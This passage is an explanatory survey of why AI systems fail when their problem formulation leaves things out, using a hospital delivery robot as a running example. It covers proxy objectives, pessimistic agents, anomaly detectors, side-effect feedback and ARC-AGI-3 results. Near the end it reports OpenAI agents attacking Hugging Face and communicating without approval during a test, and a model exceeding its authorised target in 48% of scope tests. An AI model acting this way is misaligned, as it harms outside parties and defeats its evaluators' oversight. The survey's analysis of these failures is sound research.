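At first the robot helps, because deliveries were slow and the wards were very quiet. Once speed and quiet are both at 0, every further gain in speed harms the staff more than it helps them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns any proxy that leaves something out. If at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy eventually takes utility below a given level $u$, however low. They prove that this holds for every $u$ exactly when the set of feasible states with utility at least $u$ is always *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or unacceptable.

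The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among feasible states with utility at least $u$, which exists by compactness. From there, the robot can lower an unnamed attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named one, which raises the proxy further. The highest proxy values therefore all belong to states with utility below $u$, and a robot that keeps optimizing will reach them.

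The condition about how far an attribute can fall matters. If the robot had a noise limiter that prevented quiet from falling below −1, it would settle at a speed of 1, where the staff's utility is −2.5, which is better than the −4.25 they started with. An incomplete objective can therefore be useful when something outside the objective limits the damage.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a video recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can total at most 100. The best feasible choice sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement sets those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to 0, for a total of 14.1. The example doesn't fully fit the theorem, because a sum of squares increases with an attribute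 only while that attribute is positive, so the loss can't grow without limit.

Dietterich also warns that in optimization generally, the best solution often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, where the model is most likely to be wrong. One response is to limit how strongly a system optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that discuss this, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's.

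### Revising the objective

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot hold constant every attribute that its proxy objective leaves out. Any increase in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but they acknowledge that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

Their other remedy is to have the designer inspect the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or turn it off. Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to turn the robot off immediately, since it might destroy a lot of quiet for a tiny gain in speed. They therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it doesn't waste resources when it trades one attribute for another.

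At each inspection, the designer names the $J$ attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the gain in utility per unit of resources. When speed is −2 and quiet is 2, a small increase in speed adds 16 times as much utility as the same increase in quiet, so she names speed. She has to stop the robot when speed and quiet both reach 0, where their sensitivities are equal. The guarantee holds for small changes, so the robot must work slowly relative to her inspections and must not interfere with them. If she can also hold the unnamed attributes constant, she can reach the best feasible state by repeatedly naming the most and least sensitive attributes.

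The designer in this model knows all $L$ attributes and how much each one currently matters, and is limited only in how many she can give the robot. A real designer who has never thought about a vaccine's temperature could revise the objective every day and still leave temperature out, unless someone notices that the vaccines are warm.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent can be cautious by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Dietterich describes *conditional value at risk*, the average payoff over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The worst 10% of trips through corridor A are the blocked ones, worth −20, so a robot that maximizes its average payoff over the worst 10% takes corridor B. Dietterich cites a proof that such an agent is also preparing for an adversary who can multiply the probabilities in its model, within a budget. Here the adversary could multiply the probability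 of a blockage by ten, from 0.1 to 1. The adversary can't add a wet floor that the model leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to a much larger set of models, which can include every computable world. Their agent also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that people know to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

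1. It updates the probabilities of its models by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models.
4. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the real mentor if this exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is 0.

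With $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ for the chosen models and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, the third step is

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and corridor B is worth 0.6. The robot has three models, in which corridor A is worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0, with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The average value of A is 0.76, so an ordinary Bayesian agent takes A. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic robot considers only the two most probable models. The worst case for A is then 0.5, so it prefers B.

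Suppose the robot is sure that the mentor would take corridor A, and draws its margin uniformly between 0 and 2. It then defers whenever it draws the best model and a margin below 0.2, which happens on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of trips. If those trips go well, the best model's probability will rise above 0.95, and the robot will start taking corridor A by itself.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

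### The guarantee about unprecedented events

Their main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true model, and $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of a second model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. No evidence gathered before $E$ can favor one model over the other. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and an action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another action or defers to the mentor.

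Cohen and Hutter thus deliberately use the fear of "hell" that can stop a dogmatic agent from learning. The designer doesn't have to describe $E$, or even think of it, as long as she gives the agent a set of models large enough to include one for every event up to some level of computational complexity.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which should raise the probability of the true model. If that probability rose to 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.999995 would be enough.

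An event in the theorem must depend only on what the agent has observed and done, including the action it is about to take. This seriously limits what the theorem guarantees for the hospital robot. After 50 dry trips with the mentor, entering corridor A is no longer unprecedented. If the robot's sensors can't detect water, its history looks the same whether the corridor is wet or dry, so the theorem doesn't rule out the robot entering a wet corridor and falling. With a moisture sensor, the theorem would cover the event "entering the corridor when the reading is high".

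The theorem also applies to good events. A sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't use the lift until the mentor has done so, even if using it is one of the robot's available actions. Once an event has happened, the guarantee no longer protects against a repeat.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs a set of world models that includes the true world and a set of mentor models that includes the real mentor's policy. An infra-Bayesian agent also plans for the worst case but needs only a true partial description of the world. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their algorithm is tractable only when the set of models is very simple, so they give no tractable algorithm for a powerful pessimistic agent. Their performance results have no time limit, so the agent may take arbitrarily long to match the mentor. In earlier experiments by Gaskett with a simpler agent that always assumed the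 worst, extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A designer could make a system cautious only in unfamiliar situations. In the basic version, the system gives each input an *anomaly score* based on how much it differs from the training examples. The system rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise proceeds as usual.

The system's own uncertainty is an unreliable score for unfamiliarity, because an unfamiliar input can produce a confident prediction. Suppose the robot's vision program reduces each image to a single number $z$ and calculates the probability that the corridor is clear as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. All the training images had values of $z$ between −3 and 3, so the program's highest probability for "clear" was 0.953. If a shiny wet floor produces a $z$ of 8, the program calculates a probability of 0.9997, higher than for any corridor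 in its training data. The probability is so high because the image is far from the boundary the program learned between clear and blocked corridors.

*Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of recognition in open environments, puts this as "uncertain is not unknown". It also argues against relying on a "background" class trained on miscellaneous objects. Such a class can include only the kinds of object somebody thought to collect.

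The error rates can be high even in simple problems. Dietterich describes a detector that was trained only on images of the letters A and B and had to identify other letters as new. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject 50% of the As and Bs. The table shows how such error rates would affect the hospital robot if it took corridor B whenever its detector rejected an image. The second detector has the 20% error rates from Dietterich's work on stream insects.

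| Detector | Wet trips it misses | Dry trips it rejects | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always corridor A | 100% | 0% | −3.14 |
| Equal error rates | 20% | 20% | 4.55 |
| More cautious threshold | 5% | 50% | 5.48 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 6.96 |

Always taking corridor B is worth 5 and needs no detector, so using the detector with equal error rates is worse than having none. The cautious detector is better, even though it rejects half the dry corridors, because a fall is so bad. To choose the threshold, the designer therefore needs to estimate how bad the unfamiliar things are, as she did for her catch-all.

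### Familiar features and winged elephants

Dietterich's *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) reviews what researchers had learned since his earlier address. He rates methods for detecting new kinds of objects by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen object from a new class gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen object from a familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In one set of tests, a neural network learned 80 classes of small photographs and then had to detect objects from 20 others. Two methods based on distance from the training examples scored 0.51 and 0.44, while three based on the network's uncertainty scored between 0.63 and 0.68.

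The best method scored 0.72. It uses the *logits*, the raw scores that a network calculates for each class before converting them into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 5 give the first class a probability of 0.993, and so do logits of 2 and −3. But the lower logits suggest that the image contains less of what the network learned to detect. The method therefore treats an image as unfamiliar when its highest logit is low. Dietterich gives a range of 0.73 to 0.91 for this method and credits some of the better results to more careful training of the classifier.

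To find out why the method works, Dietterich and Guyer looked at how a network arranges images internally. Images from the classes it had learned moved outward from the center as the network separated them. Most images from new classes stayed near the center, and others landed among the known classes, which helps explain why looking for distant outliers works poorly. They then blurred the objects in photographs to see which internal features responded to the object itself. The highest logit depended mainly on features whose activity dropped when the object was blurred.

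Dietterich concludes that these networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A network trained without images of elephants may detect that an elephant's head doesn't match anything in its training data, without responding to the trunk or tusks. A network trained on elephants will classify an elephant with wings as an elephant and ignore the wings. A familiar object that is partly hidden can cause a false alarm.

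A wet hospital corridor poses the same problem as the winged elephant, because the walls, doors and handrails look familiar and only the water is new. A detector of this kind might accept the wet corridor but reject a dry one in which a trolley hides the handrail.

Detecting a change across many inputs is easier than judging a single input. Dietterich's 2017 article describes programs that compare the latest $k$ inputs with the previous $k$. If a new cleaning firm changed how the corridor looked, such a program might detect the change, but only after about $k$ trips, and the robot could fall several times before then.

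A detector also doesn't repair the formulation. According to Dietterich, engineers can handle a new category of object by collecting examples and retraining the system, but a new hazard may require them to define new state variables and add sensors. In 2024, he judged that existing detection methods perform poorly with deep learning, and that the logit method works better only if the network's features separate new objects from familiar ones. He expected networks trained on much broader data to have better features.

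### Correction after deployment

People often discover gaps by watching what a system does. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases in which a system did its assigned task but had unwanted effects. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and spread them around the house. Another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that appeared only after the product reached Asia.

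In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that wouldn't leave the road. Their instruction to avoid obstacles matched what the passengers wanted, but the cars' software didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds. Engineers later added it. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this case to argue that unwanted side effects can occur even when the objective is right.

A deployed agent can learn about side effects from feedback. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that keeps its original model of the task and adds a penalty function for side effects. The agent collects feedback about its actions, trains a program to predict the penalty in other situations, and makes a new plan.

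The task has priority, but the designer allows some *slack*, the amount of expected reward that the agent may give up to reduce side effects. To find the minimum slack needed to avoid all side effects, the method removes every action that has one and calculates how much the best plan's expected reward falls. Suppose corridors A and B have their original payoffs of 7 and 5, but the robot's wheels scratch the floor of A. Avoiding the scratches reduces the reward by 2, so a robot with a slack of 2 takes corridor B and one with a slack of 1 takes A.

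The experiments used two simulated tasks, each in five versions on a grid of 15 × 15 squares. In one, an agent had to push a box to its goal quickly without knowing that the box would dirty a rug. In the other, a car could save time by driving fast through puddles, splashing anyone nearby. Severe side effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones a penalty of 5. An "oracle" stood in for a person and gave the agent feedback in several ways:

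- **Exact penalties** for randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries.
- **Strict approval**, which rejected every action with a side effect, did about as well when the side effects were avoidable. When they weren't, it did worse, because the agent couldn't tell mild effects from severe ones.
- **Lenient approval** rejected only actions with severe effects, so the agent didn't learn to avoid the mild ones.
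- **Corrections** during a task required relatively little feedback, but somebody had to watch constantly.
- **Demonstrations** were less reliable. They gave no information about states that the demonstrator didn't visit, and the agent treated any difference from its own plan as a sign of a side effect.

The agent could also learn by exploring in a simulator that supplied the penalties, which worked well in these tasks. But somebody would first have to build a simulator that included the side effect.

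When the side effects could be avoided, doing so typically required a slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. But collecting feedback can take a long time. The experiments used up to 7,000 queries, which would take a person more than 19 hours at ten seconds each.

In another test, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of surface from the box-pushing agent's state, so the agent could predict the penalty only from whether it was pushing the box. The same action in the same state now caused a side effect only some of the time, so the agent couldn't learn when to avoid that action, and its performance suffered. Feedback can therefore supply a missing penalty, but it may not help if the agent also lacks the feature on which the penalty depends. Unlike Innes and colleagues' agent, this one can't respond to conflicting feedback by asking for a new variable.

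Even with the right features, this method is unsuitable for side effects that threaten safety, because it puts the task first. It also assumes that a side effect appears immediately after the action that causes it. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to side effects that arise from interactions between agents. In the hospital, for instance, two robots might each leave enough room for a bed to pass but together block the corridor. In tests in two domains, the paper's cooperative method outperformed methods in which the agents didn't collaborate.

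### Changing the surroundings instead

Sometimes it is easier to change the agent's environment than the agent. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping* and cite Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. In their method, the agent plans its task and shows a person some sample routes. The person looks for side effects, chooses a change such as moving a rug, and asks the agent to plan again. The person keeps the change only if it reduces the side effects and the agent can still do its task within the allowed slack.

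The agent doesn't need a concept of rugs for this to work. Nor would the hospital robot need a concept of water: a porter who saw a sample route through corridor A at six in the morning could ask the cleaners to mop at another time. This works only if the porter connects the route with the mopping and the hospital can change the cleaning schedule. The method can also fail if no available change reduces the side effects enough.

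### Explanations and near misses

An explanation can show a reviewer what the robot considered as well as the route it will take, which is why Doshi-Velez and Kim connected interpretability with incompleteness. If the robot reports only that corridor A is the best route, the porter has little reason to object. If it also shows him its table of probabilities and payoffs, he can see that the calculation leaves out the condition of the floor.

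The explanation has to be complete enough that a reader can see what is missing, but short enough to read, since a missing feature is easy to overlook in a model with hundreds of them. The reviewer must also know something the designer didn't. A designer who reviews her own robot may not notice a gap, because the explanation contains everything she thought of.

Accident records can prompt the same kind of review, but a system may fail to record near misses. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car that must keep two meters away from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps clear. The car measures more than two meters and logs no problem, although it would have come too close if the pedestrian hadn't moved. In the hospital, a nurse might repeatedly dry the floor just before the robot arrives. The robot's log would contain no falls, and only the nurse would know that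 drying the floor had prevented them.

Dietterich points to research on organizations that run dangerous operations with few accidents. Their staff assume that the system has failures nobody has seen yet, and treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms of those failures. He suggests that designers should keep the whole design process "on standby" so that they can return to it when something unexpected happens. People therefore have to keep reviewing the system, and to report anomalies such as the nurse's cloth as well as accidents such as the robot's falls.

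### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts between people. A contract is *incomplete* if it doesn't specify what should happen in every state of the world. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared such contracts with the objectives that designers give AI systems, and argued that legal and economic research could help with those objectives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare gaps in AI objectives to gaps in contracts. Both can arise by mistake. People also leave terms out of contracts because some are hard to enforce or because thinking through and drafting every term costs too much, and designers leave sources of value out of objectives because some are hard to measure or because engineering is expensive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also relates reward design to the economics of hiring someone whose actions the employer can't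 fully observe.

Employers can leave a great deal out of contracts with people because outside norms fill many of the gaps. A human courier whose contract mentions only speed still knows that he shouldn't push a trolley over a patient's foot or leave a vaccine on a radiator. If he does, his employer or a court can hold him to standards the contract doesn't state.

These norms can affect a robot indirectly. If the hospital is liable for spoiled vaccines, it has a reason to keep someone responsible for finding gaps in the robot's formulation. To follow the norm on its own, the robot would need to recognize when the norm applies, such as when a vaccine is getting too warm.

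## Whether broadly trained AI systems escape the limit

People have written down much of what a human courier knows about vaccines and radiators, and *language models* learn from that writing. A language model is a program trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and it can then write text or computer code. If someone asks a current model what could go wrong when a robot delivers medicine, it can usually mention wet floors and warm vaccines, even though no designer listed them. A hospital that put such a model in charge of its robot might no longer depend on what one designer happened to think of.

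Some writers argue that this wouldn't help enough, because the limit applies to anything that runs on a computer.

### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings offer it. Their main example is an engine block. Its purpose is to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down paper, store bottles of wine in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on one of its corners. The argument runs roughly as follows:

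1. General intelligence requires an agent to find and use new affordances, as when somebody stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it cracks coconuts.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from an *ontology*, the objects, properties and operations defined for it beforehand. It can combine these in new ways, but it can't discover a property that the ontology doesn't at least implicitly contain.
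4. An algorithm therefore can't find genuinely new affordances, so it can't have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues think that organisms can do this because they maintain themselves and so have needs, which make some features of the world matter to them. On their account, nothing matters to an algorithm, so it has no way to tell which features are relevant.

They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it would have no reason to think this more useful than discovering that the block can move to the left. If the solution takes several such discoveries, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut cracks.

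If the solution takes five particular moves in a row, and each has a 1-in-100 chance of coming up at random, a robot with no sign of progress needs about 10 billion attempts at the whole sequence on average. A robot that could recognize each correct move immediately would need to try about 500 moves. This suggests that the robot mainly lacks knowledge of what tends to be useful. People have this knowledge, and a program might acquire it from what they have written.

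### What an ontology implicitly contains

The third premise depends heavily on the word "implicitly". Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could find out how to open the coconut if it had three things: a list of properties that includes the engine block's rigid, sharp corners, a rule that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. Cracking a coconut on the block follows from these, although none of them describes that use. A program that simulated the physics could work it out from shapes, masses and strengths, even if its programmer had never thought about coconuts.

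If an ontology implicitly contains everything that follows from its general rules, the premise is true but excludes very little. Limiting the ontology to the uses the programmer had in mind would make the premise exclude a lot, but would also make it false.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which can form a huge number of structures but only by fitting together in predefined ways. Adding tape and a cutter makes it impossible to list the components, because a person can cut a brick into any shape. But a program can describe a cut brick without such a list, by storing the coordinates of its surfaces as precisely as its memory allows.

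Text works in much the same way. The 26 letters and a space are enough to write an unlimited number of descriptions, and someone can choose this alphabet without having thought of any of those descriptions. So even if nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, a program may be able to describe a use that nobody has listed. An agent that writes text or code also has options its designer never listed, like the mathematician whom Halpern and colleagues imagined searching a space of English texts. For example, if the hospital gave the robot an email account, the robot could ask the porter to send the lift.

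The physical world can also give an old command a new effect. *Emergence of Organisms* describes a robot that sweeps a floor that has bumps near the robot's charging sockets. The robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it can now reach the sockets faster. Without any concept of a dent, it could learn to steer toward the bumps by timing its trips, just as the hospital robot could learn to avoid corridor A by logging its payoffs.

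Roli and colleagues anticipate an objection based on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models. They reply that the training setup still determines a system's ontology, because the system can find correlations only among the variables in its data. They add that designers choose the function that measures success in training. The second point seems stronger, because broad training doesn't by itself ensure that a system aims at the right thing. Even AIXI delivers warm vaccines if its reward ignores temperature. The first point again raises the question of what an ontology implicitly contains.

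Their contrast with organisms also needs more support. They grant that somebody can always extend a formal model to cover a new behavior, and add that this process never ends. But human designers never finish either, and the fact that the process never ends doesn't mean a program can't extend its own model. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar objection to a book by Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. He argues that the book shows only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible.

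Roli and colleagues take seriously the possibility that no experiment could distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the agency of an organism. They answer that their account explains more about living things. That may be so, but a robot that found the lift through such imitation would still deliver the medicine to the ward.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) extended the argument to language models. Jaeger contrasts the small world of an algorithm, where every problem is well defined, with the large world in which organisms live. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he describes the difference as the ability to judge which problems are worth solving.

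### A limit that applies to people too

Fauriat (2026) makes a related argument in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* but doesn't exempt organisms. Any reasoning system, human or automated, works from a finite specification of what is relevant, which he calls a *frame*. What lies outside the frame "does not appear at all", even as a wider error bar. For example, the financial models in use before 2008 never produced a scenario in which mortgages failed together in different parts of the country, so they did not assign it even a very uncertain probability.

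Fauriat also uses the old example of a turkey that grows more confident every morning that it will be fed, and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday. The hospital robot that logged only "clear" and "blocked" had the same problem.

However, "at all" is too strong if the missing factor affects something the agent records. The payoffs of trips through corridor A have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 9 without falls and about 72 with a fall on 2% of trips. A robot that logged every payoff would therefore estimate greater uncertainty after its first fall, even with no concept of water. Fauriat's claim is still right about the trips before that fall, and a single fall may destroy the robot.

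Fauriat expects machine-learning practitioners to reply that large models no longer have this problem. He thinks the frame has only moved from the explicit rules that programmers used to write to the training data, the design of the network, and the measure of error that training reduces. He holds that more data and computing power make the frame harder to see but do not remove it. A method for checking frames cannot solve the problem either, because it has to specify what to check and is therefore another frame.

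This regress supports the conclusion that no system can certify its own list as complete. It doesn't show how much a particular system leaves out, and Fauriat accepts that some frames are better than others. A model trained on thousands of accident reports might miss something about corridor A, but it would probably miss less than a two-column table would.

Fauriat thinks new considerations can enter an agent's frame when someone outside the frame points them out or when the agent comes across them by exploring. His own article may be an example of the first, because a language model seems to have widened his frame. He chose the directions himself, but he discloses that the model wrote the prose and that he could not have covered so many disciplines without its help in exploring the literature.

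### Expressing a possibility and considering it

An agent may be able to express a possibility without ever considering it, and the universal prior has the same weakness. For example, the phrase "send the robot by the lift" has 26 characters. There are 27²⁶, or about 1.6 × 10³⁷, strings of letters and spaces of that length, and a computer checking a billion per second would need more than 10²⁰ years to go through them all.

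A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and gives sensible sentences far more probability than gibberish, so it doesn't search blindly. Suppose the robot's model writes a list of hazards before each delivery, and each list has a 0.2 probability of mentioning wet floors. The chance that at least one of ten independent lists mentions them is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For a hazard with a one-in-a-million probability of appearing in each list, the chance would be about 1 in 100,000. The model can express both hazards equally well, but in practice only wet floors are likely to appear in its lists.

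In Fritz and Lederman's terms, a language model can conceive of a wet floor, so if it overlooks one, it has failed to attend to the possibility, as the designer did. Reminding the model that floors can be wet would be enough to make it consider this, while the original robot would need a new column.

Broad training helps less with local facts. The porter knows that Corridor B closes during fire drills, but this may not appear in any text the model was trained on. The model might still ask whether either route ever closes, since corridors in other hospitals do.

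A model can also mention a hazard but weigh it incorrectly. It could write a sensible warning about wet floors, give them a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%, and send the robot down corridor A anyway. Once the model has identified the hazard, the remaining problem is ordinary uncertainty, and the robot can improve its estimate by keeping records.

### Games without instructions

The best evidence on whether current systems can work out a formulation for themselves comes from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as a set of 135 novel games, 110 of them private. Each game has several levels, and the agent has to find out how the game works by playing it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes what the agent has and lacks at the start, and the table below puts this in the terms of a formulation.

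| Part of the formulation | What the agent receives | What it has to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Some of: five keys, an undo key, clicks on any cell | What each action does |
| States | Images of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colors | What the objects are and which features matter |
| Transitions | Nothing | The rules of the game |
| Objective | An instruction to win | What counts as winning |

The image may not show the whole state. *Memento 3* (2026) mentions a game whose last level hides everything outside the player's local view. Later levels can also introduce new rules, so a description that was good enough for the first level may be incomplete by the third.

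The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and included it only if at least two of them finished every level, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%, of the credit for that level. A low score can therefore mean that an agent finished some levels very inefficiently.

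When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games used to test commercial models, at 0.50%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got that score with the foundation's Standard *harness* (the software that connects the model to the game), which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and in one of these runs it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

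One result from March helps explain the early failures. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness, and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built after studying three other public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the images well enough but needed people to supply a suitable strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) instead attributes performance on the benchmark more to perception than to planning. If the foundation is right, people had supplied part of the problem formulation, and it worked only where it fitted the game.

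Astra developed more of the problem formulation itself. It invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game.

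That last program would help reveal a gap. The games are deterministic, so one failed prediction shows that the agent's model of the game is wrong somewhere, but in the hospital, a blocked corridor might only be bad luck. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

These results count against a strong reading of Roli and colleagues' third premise, because nobody gave Astra the categories it used. The 64 × 64 grid did already contain every possible image, as Roli and colleagues could reply, but there are about 10⁴⁹³² such images, so being confined to this ontology is hardly a restriction. The results are less informative about missing actions. Each turn offers at most 4,096 cells to click and six keys, and every game can be won with those, so the agent never has to find an action outside the interface,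 whereas the robot would have to if it had no way to call the lift.

Training may also explain part of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one game with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. It also fits Fauriat's view that a system can be general across its training data without being general across the world. The foundation designed its private games to differ from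 the public ones, which reduces the worry but doesn't remove it.

### When the task looks complete

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 faces a game with no instructions, so it has an obvious reason to look for missing rules. But most tasks people give agents come with instructions that seem complete, so the agent has to notice for itself when something is missing.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that existing agents rarely do this. In their review of *proactive* agents, which make suggestions or take steps without waiting for a request, they find that the agents usually choose actions within a task description they take for granted. The agents treat ignorance as uncertainty about known variables, so they can be confident in a description that omits an important variable.

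Kaur and colleagues sort the work into six categories and judge how far each one deals with different kinds of ignorance. Only one category, systems that ask people to clarify what they want or help them make sense of a problem, gets even partial credit for unknown unknowns. A delivery agent of this kind might ask which ward needs the vaccine, to fill in a variable it already has. Asking whether the vaccine has to stay cold would add a variable that nobody had mentioned, and they think these systems may not do this.

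Their ratings are based on reading the literature, not on an experiment, and much of the work they cover is several years older than Opus 5 or Astra. A recent model might ask about temperature without any special method. But the success of such models in games where they are told that there are no instructions isn't good evidence that they would ask.

Kaur and colleagues also warn that an agent's early actions can destroy the evidence of its mistake. If the robot moved the ward's only thermometer to clear a path, nobody would find out that the vaccines were warm. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and raise so many possible omissions that people stop listening. Kaur and colleagues recommend that how strongly an agent intervenes should depend on how well it understands the situation. They draw on research into workplaces, where initiative does the most good when mistakes are easy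 to correct. On this view, the robot could freely suggest a different time for mopping, but it shouldn't change a patient's dose just because it suspects that the prescription has left something out.

### When only the designer's list is too short

The designer of the original robot knew every action it could take, even if she didn't know everything that could happen to it. But an agent that writes code may be able to represent and carry out an action that its designer or evaluator never considered. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test in July had attacked the company Hugging Face and communicated in ways their evaluators had not approved.

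The agents' formulation included these actions, but the evaluators hadn't planned for them in the test. An agent with more options also has more ways to do harm, as when a robot that can send any radio code sets off the sprinklers.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, but the difference is large. The designers had the incident in mind, so they already knew to test for this kind of behavior, and a score of zero is little evidence about other kinds.

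An evaluator can list what the agent may do and forbid everything else, without having to list the forbidden actions. Unlike the catch-all in the robot's table, this rule needs no probability or payoff. The hospital could let the robot use two corridors, the lift and an email account for contacting the porter. But the robot could use the account to ask a nurse to prop open a fire door, and someone would still have to notice.
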